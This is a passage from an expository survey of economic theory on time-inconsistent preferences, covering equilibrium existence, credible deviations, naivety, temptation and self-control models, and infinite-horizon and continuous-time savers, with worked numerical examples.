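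Kodritsch gives a condition under which this happens. Suppose that past choices do not affect which actions a self can take or how it ranks the possible continuations. Then if some path is at least as good as an equilibrium path for every self, and better for at least one, it is also an equilibrium path. A plan can support the better path by switching to the original equilibrium as soon as any self departs. The departing self would then do no better than in the original equilibrium, so it has no reason to depart.

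Without that condition, every self may end up with a bad outcome. Kodritsch gives an example in which someone has to do a task exactly once in three periods. Doing it in period 1, 2 or 3 brings an immediate reward of 0, 5 or 1 and a later cost of 1, 8 or 0, respectively. With β = 0.5, self 2 would rather do the task, which is worth 5 − ½(8) = 1, than leave it to self 3, which is worth ½(1) = 0.5. Self 1 foresees this and does the task immediately, because doing so is worth −½(1) = −0.5, while leaving it to self 2 is worth ½(5 − 8) = −1.5.

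All three selves would be better off if self 3 did the task. Selves 1 and 2 would each get 0.5 and self 3 would get 1, whereas each gets −0.5 when self 1 does it. But this is the only equilibrium, so no refinement can select a better one. The result about better paths does not apply, because once self 1 has done the task nobody can do it again.

Ferreira and Maschler (1992), in *Credible Equilibria in Games with Utilities Changing During the Play*, criticize Peleg and Yaari's use of Nash equilibrium because it only considers one self changing its strategy at a time. The selves of one person can coordinate a joint change quite easily, though separate people may find it hard. But rejecting a plan whenever some group of selves could gain by leaving it together would be too strict, since later members of the group might not go through with the change.

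Their solution is to count only credible deviations. A self can propose new strategies for itself and some later selves. The proposal is credible if the proposer strictly gains, if each of those later selves strictly prefers to comply given that the others do, and if no later self can make a credible proposal to change the new plan. A credible equilibrium is a plan with no credible deviation. Ferreira and Maschler prove that every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has at least one credible equilibrium. They also prove that when tastes do not change, the credible equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria.

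In the four-period problem, this rules out the Nash equilibrium in which self 1 gets 1.8. At γ = 0.4, self 2 can propose that it eat 1 and that self 3 wait. Self 2 gains 0.1, and self 3 prefers to wait. The same proposal fails at γ = 0.5 because self 3 is indifferent and has no reason to accept it, and the perfect equilibrium survives.

But a less reasonable plan also survives. Suppose self 3 always waits, self 2 always eats 1, and self 1 picks γ = 0.4 and gets 1.6. At γ = 0.51 self 3 would eat at once. If self 2 realised this, it would use the account, and self 1 would get 1.69. But self 1 cannot credibly propose this change. Self 2 will use the account only if it expects self 3 to eat at once, but if self 2 does use the account, self 3 never acts and so has no reason to prefer its new strategy. Allowing joint deviations therefore does not remove the need to require sensible choices off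 the path.

### Should the person have foresight at all?

All of these equilibria assume that selves correctly predict one another. Tyson complains that economists adopted this assumption without much argument. In an influential 1997 paper on saving, David Laibson called it standard practice to model a consumer as a sequence of selves playing a game, and cited Pollak, Peleg and Yaari, and Goldman. Tyson replies that these researchers were trying to repair Strotz's theory of the sophisticated agent. They did not ask whether real savers are sophisticated in this sense, so they could not have shown that the assumption suits any particular application.

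Laibson observed that people hold a lot of their wealth in forms that are hard to spend, such as houses, businesses and pensions. He took this as evidence that investors sometimes "prefer to constrain their own future choices", which a naive person would see no need to do. Tyson grants that this is partly true but points out, as Laibson conceded, that people have other reasons to buy a house. Tyson also suggests that matched and tax-favoured retirement plans may be better understood as incentives that paternalistic employers and governments designed to change other people's behaviour.

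Tyson seems right to object that holding an illiquid asset is weak evidence of foresight if the asset also pays better or provides somewhere to live. Gul and Pesendorfer describe a more direct test, which is to remove an option the person will not choose and see whether this changes how they value the problem beforehand. In the four-period problem with γ fixed at 0.4, self 2 will turn down the locked account. In period 0, a sophisticated person who weights all periods equally values this problem at 2.6 with or without the account. A naive person expects to use the account, so they value the problem at 3 with it and 2.6 without it, even though their eventual consumption is the same either way.

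Whether people foresee their own changes of taste affects how much the existence problem matters, because a naive person doesn't face it. Each naive self picks the best path still open to it, and under the usual continuity assumptions a best path always exists. Tyson expects a satisfactory account of real behaviour to combine naive and sophisticated elements, and the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin had already proposed a model of partial naivety in 2001. To the extent that people foresee their changes of taste, though, a theory of their behaviour needs assumptions about how they settle ties and how much of the past they take into account.

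## Ways to recover simple or continuous plans

The simplest plans are Markov plans, which depend only on the current state. A saver then needs only one savings amount for each period and level of wealth, whereas a perfect equilibrium may need a different amount for each history that leads there. Economists would also like the value of a problem to change only slightly when the problem does, since otherwise a small error in measuring an interest rate could overturn the theory's predictions. The general existence theorems for perfect equilibrium guarantee neither property, and Bernheim and Ray note that Markov plans do not generally exist.

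### Noise in production

Bernheim and Ray showed that, with finitely many periods, even a small amount of smooth uncertainty in production restores Markov plans. A person who saves a given amount then cannot know exactly how much the next self will have.

The four-period problem illustrates why this helps, though this is not their proof. Suppose self 1 aims for a number g and eats 1 − g. Selves 2 and 3 then face γ, which is g plus random noise distributed uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01. If g is at most 0.49, self 3 would wait, self 2 eats 1, and self 1 gets 2 − g. If g is at least 0.51, self 2 uses the locked account and self 1 gets 2.2 − g. Between these points, the chance that self 2 uses the account rises steadily from 0 to 1, so self 1's expected utility rises in a straight line from 1.51 to 1.69. Self 1 now has a best choice, g = 0.51.

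Self 3 is still indifferent at γ = 0.5, but this value has probability zero, so it doesn't matter how self 3 breaks the tie. The same is true in the second four-period problem, where self 1 wanted self 3 to wait. With the same noise, self 1's best choice there is g = 0.49, worth 1.49. One rule for self 3 therefore works in both problems, so self 3 no longer has to remember whether self 2 had an account to turn down.

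The noise has to be smooth. If a coin flip added either exactly 0.01 or exactly −0.01, aiming for 0.51 would produce γ = 0.5 half the time. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's rule for ties, self 1 would get 1.59 at g = 0.51 but almost 1.69 just above it, and would again have no best choice. The noise also has to come before the tied self chooses, because uncertainty about what self 4 will receive would still leave self 3 exactly indifferent at some γ.

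Noise helps less with continuity. When the locked account lets self 2 eat x instead of 0.4, the equilibrium path without noise jumps as x passes 0.25. With noise, self 1's expected utility changes continuously with x, but its choice still jumps at x ≈ 0.258, where it is indifferent between aiming for 0.4 and aiming for about 0.506. The person in period 0, who weights all periods equally, is not indifferent between these, so the value they assign to the problem jumps from 2.60 just below that point to about 2.71 just above it.

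### Should the selves play a game at all?

Economists solve most dynamic problems recursively, but when tastes change they usually model the problem as a game and look for a perfect equilibrium. Caplin and Leahy (2006), in *The recursive approach to time inconsistency*, argue against this switch. They define a class of problems with finitely many periods, uncertainty and changing preferences, and prove that a recursively optimal strategy exists for these problems.

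Ties are central to the disagreement. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2022) report in *Time-consistent equilibria in dynamic models with recursive payoffs and behavioral discounting* that Caplin and Leahy think an indifferent self will, and should, break ties in favour of earlier selves. This seems natural if the selves are one person, who would have little reason to break a tie just to deter an earlier self.

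Favouring earlier selves does not settle how to break a tie when those selves disagree, as selves 1 and 2 do in the four-period problem. If self 2's preference prevails, no plan exists. A recursive approach therefore needs either a class of problems without such conflicts or a way to make ties unimportant, such as adding uncertainty. In the noisy version, working backwards gives g = 0.51 without any self having to deter another.

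### Temptation instead of changing tastes

Gul and Pesendorfer keep the recursion but change the preferences. In their model a person can resist a tempting option at a cost. The β–δ version uses a formula from a 2002 paper by Krusell, Kuruscu and Smith. If W′ is the value of the menu an option leaves for the next period, the value of the current menu is the maximum over its options of

u(c) + δW′ − α[M − (u(c) + βδW′)],

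where M is the largest value of u(c) + βδW′ on the menu. The first two terms are what the option is worth to someone without present bias. The bracket measures how much more tempting the most tempting option is, and α is the cost of resisting each unit of temptation.

In the four-period problem, self 3's menu is to eat γ now or wait and leave 1 for period 4. With α = 9 and γ = 0.52, the self-control needed to wait lowers the value of waiting by 9 × (0.52 − 0.5) = 0.18, from 1 to 0.82. Eating at once is worth 0.52, so the person waits. As γ rises, resisting takes more self-control, and at γ = 0.55 both options are worth 0.55. Above that, the person eats at once.

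| γ | Strotz's model | α = 9 | α = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.982 | 0.802 |
| 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.910 | 0.510 |
| 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The table gives the value of this menu before period 3. In Strotz's model, the value drops from 1 to 0.5 just above γ = 0.5. With a finite α, it falls steeply but continuously. The person's choice still switches suddenly, at γ = 0.55 when α = 9, but only where the two options are equally good once the cost of self-control is included.

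The whole problem then has a solution. For α = 9, the best γ in period 1 is about 0.522, and the person uses the locked account in period 2. At this γ, the menu for period 3 is worth 0.8, so eating 1 in period 2 has a temptation value of 1 + ½(0.8) = 1.4, the same as using the account. If γ were slightly lower, eating 1 would be more tempting, and using the account would take self-control. For any α of 3 or more, the best γ is 0.5 + 0.2/α, so it approaches 0.5 as α rises and self-control becomes harder.

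Gul and Pesendorfer's Theorem 6 applies to problems built from a finite set of consumption levels. For any preferences of Strotz's kind over these problems, there are continuous self-control preferences over the full range of consumption that rank the problems in the same way. The proof makes α so large that the smallest positive loss from resisting temptation outweighs the largest possible gain. Such an α exists because there is a smallest positive loss when the options are finite in number.

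They conclude that no finite data set can distinguish Strotz's model from the self-control preferences that approximate it. This is correct, but α may have to depend on the data. If γ is a multiple of 0.01, an α above 49 makes the person eat at once at γ = 0.51, as Strotz's model requires. If γ is a multiple of 0.001, α has to be above 499. An observer who chose α first could therefore reject that value with a finer experiment.

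No finite set of choices that fits Strotz's model can refute the whole class of self-control preferences, but some choices that fit self-control preferences do refute Strotz's model. With α = 9 and γ = 0.52, for example, the menu is worth 0.82, which is less than waiting would be worth alone and more than eating at once would be. Strotz's model rules out this ranking because it assumes that the person cares only about what they will end up choosing, so however we divide a menu, the whole must be exactly as good as one of its parts.

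#### One person whose preferences do not change

Gul and Pesendorfer also use temptation to give a different account of who benefits from commitment. Suppose someone in period 0 chooses an illiquid asset, which they can't spend in period 1, over a liquid one because they know they would spend the liquid one as soon as they could. If their period 0 and period 1 selves have different tastes, this choice helps the first self and harms the second, so its effect on welfare is ambiguous.

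On the temptation reading, the person ranks the outcomes the same way in every period. They most prefer to hold the illiquid asset and consume little in period 1, then to hold the liquid asset and spend it, and they least prefer to hold the liquid asset and struggle not to spend it. If they have the liquid asset, they spend it because resisting would be worse than spending, but even by their period 1 preferences they would have been better off without it. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest judging a policy, such as a tax on high consumption, by whether the person would vote for it in the period when it is introduced.

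Both readings fit the same choices, so the case for the second is partly convenience. It makes welfare judgements easier, but only by assuming that someone who regrets having a liquid asset is in the same position as someone whose tastes have changed. The second reading is hard to apply to a person who spends the money in period 1 and sincerely says they are glad to have it.

### Savers with no last period

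Backward induction cannot start if there is no last period. Researchers usually look instead for a stationary Markov plan, a single rule g that gives consumption for each level of wealth s in every period. The rule must be a best choice for the current self when all later selves use it.

Harris and Laibson proved in 2001 that β–δ savers have such a plan in a class of smooth models with uncertainty. They obtained well-behaved plans, Gul and Pesendorfer note, by restricting the decision problems and treating the selves as players. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) also credits Harris and Laibson with a generalised Euler equation, which links consumption in successive periods. It contrasts their result with Krusell and Smith's finding that a standard growth model with β–δ preferences has a continuum of equilibria. A simple plan may therefore exist without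 giving a definite prediction.

Balbus and colleagues prove existence without uncertainty for β at most 1, if wealth is bounded, utility is continuous, increasing and strictly concave, and production is continuous and increasing. Let U(s) be the value of following g from wealth s with ordinary exponential discounting, and let s′ be next period's wealth. Then

U(s) = u(g(s)) + δU(s′),

while the current self chooses c to maximise u(c) + βδU(s′). Dividing this maximum by β gives u(g(s))/β + δU(s′), which exceeds U(s) by (1 − β)u(g(s))/β. So

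U(s) = (1/β) max[u(c) + βδU(s′)] − ((1 − β)/β)u(g(s)).

When β = 1, the correction disappears and the equation becomes the usual Bellman equation of dynamic programming. Otherwise, the plan must both solve the equation and be the choice that attains the maximum. Balbus and colleagues prove that such a plan exists.

Their proof breaks ties in favour of saving more, which earlier selves prefer when β is below 1. This works because, with concave utility, a richer self never saves less than a poorer one, so any jump in saving as wealth rises is upwards. The tie-breaking rule gives the higher amount at the jump itself, so an earlier self that wants that amount can leave exactly the wealth at which saving jumps. In the four-period problem, raising γ has the opposite effect because it makes self 3 stop waiting. If β is above 1, earlier selves prefer less saving, so the proof has to break ties in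 favour of saving less.

Earlier results needed narrower assumptions. According to Balbus and colleagues, Cao and Werning's 2018 theorem for deterministic savers required a positive minimum level of assets and a gross interest rate below 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ). With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the interest rate must be below about 10.5 per cent.

β–δ preferences are also unusually convenient because earlier selves agree about everything that happens after a later self's current consumption. With a bias that lasts for several periods, they may weight those consequences differently. Balbus and colleagues show that the objective can then lose the continuity property that guarantees a best choice, and note that counterexamples exist without uncertainty. They restore existence by requiring that no single level of next period's wealth has positive probability, whatever the person saves. This extends the idea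 behind Bernheim and Ray's repair to savers without a last period.

The same condition gives a reason to ignore the past. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2023), in *Dynastic preferences, recursive utility and time consistency*, point out that when chance spreads out the next state in this way, someone who sees only the current state cannot work out what earlier decision-makers did. They also find Markov equilibria that repeat in cycles or change over time, so a plan can vary by period without depending on history.

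Uncertainty about tastes can also make simple plans possible. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies people who choose from a list of actions, each with its own independent random shock to utility. With these shocks, sophisticated β–δ agents have a stationary plan over an infinite horizon. The paper's discussion of earlier work suggests that without them, selves may need to randomise even in a problem with finitely many states. The shocks are also useful for estimation because they explain why people in the same observed circumstances choose differently.

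### Continuous time

In continuous time a self that controls only one instant cannot change how much cake is left. He and Zhou explain that researchers therefore let each self control a short interval of length ε and then let the interval shrink. Suppose everyone follows a strategy û, and the self at time t considers using another strategy a until t + ε. If J is that self's utility, û is an equilibrium when

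lim sup as ε → 0 of [J(a until t + ε, then û) − J(û)]/ε ≤ 0

for every time, state and alternative a. He and Zhou credit Ekeland and Lazrak with the first formal definition for problems without uncertainty. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) places this approach in the line of Strotz, Pollak, and Peleg and Yaari.

Strotz also gave each self a short interval, but he held consumption outside it fixed, whereas here the rules stay fixed and consumption adjusts. Suppose the person who gives a delay of k the weight 1/(1 + k) has one unit of time to finish a cake under log utility, and later selves eat at rates proportional to what is left. If the current self has x left and eats at rate c for a short time ε, it gains ε ln c and reduces every later rate by a fraction of about cε/x. This loses it about cεH/x in total, where H is the sum of the discount weights over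 the remaining time. The self therefore maximises ln c − cH/x and chooses c = x/H. At the start x = 1 and H = ln 2, so it eats at a rate of 1.44, the same as on Pollak's path.

The definition misses some small gains. If departing from a strategy for an interval of length ε improves utility by ε², the gain divided by ε goes to zero as the interval shrinks, so the strategy still counts as an equilibrium even though the self would do better by departing. A strong equilibrium rules this out by requiring that departures bring no gain once the interval is short enough. But according to He and Zhou, He and Jiang showed in 2019 that three well-known investment and consumption problems have no strong equilibrium. He and Jiang proposed an intermediate definition under which all three have an equilibrium.

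Proving that an equilibrium exists in general is harder still. An equilibrium is a strategy that is the current self's best response when later selves are expected to follow it too. In 2021 He and Zhou knew of very few existence theorems, and those they described required that the person's choices not affect the volatility of the random state. Researchers had mostly found a formula for a particular problem and then checked that it was an equilibrium.

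Two recent papers extend these results to an infinite horizon. Wei and Yong (2025), in *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon*, assume that discounting is exponential for all delays beyond some T₀. They can then treat the distant future as an ordinary consistent problem and solve a time-inconsistent one only up to T₀. They describe this as people becoming rational after a long time. Treating someone who reaches that distant future as a consistent planner is a strong assumption, because the exponential discounting applies to long delays, not late dates, and that person will again discount the following days non-exponentially.

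*Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a small reward for randomising, so that each self chooses better actions with higher probability but never switches abruptly from one to another. They prove that the altered problem has an equilibrium and that, as the reward shrinks to zero, a sequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original problem, which may still involve randomisation.

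The four-period problem shows why randomisation may remain in the limit. Suppose only self 3 receives such a reward. Self 1 then chooses the smallest γ at which self 3 is likely enough to eat at once for self 2 to use the locked account. As the reward shrinks, γ approaches 0.5 and self 3's probability of eating at once approaches 0.4.

Wang and colleagues also need the state to move randomly whatever the person does, and they let the person control only its average direction. They leave the case where choices also affect volatility for later work. This excludes many ordinary investment problems, because moving money from bonds into shares changes the risk as well as the expected return.
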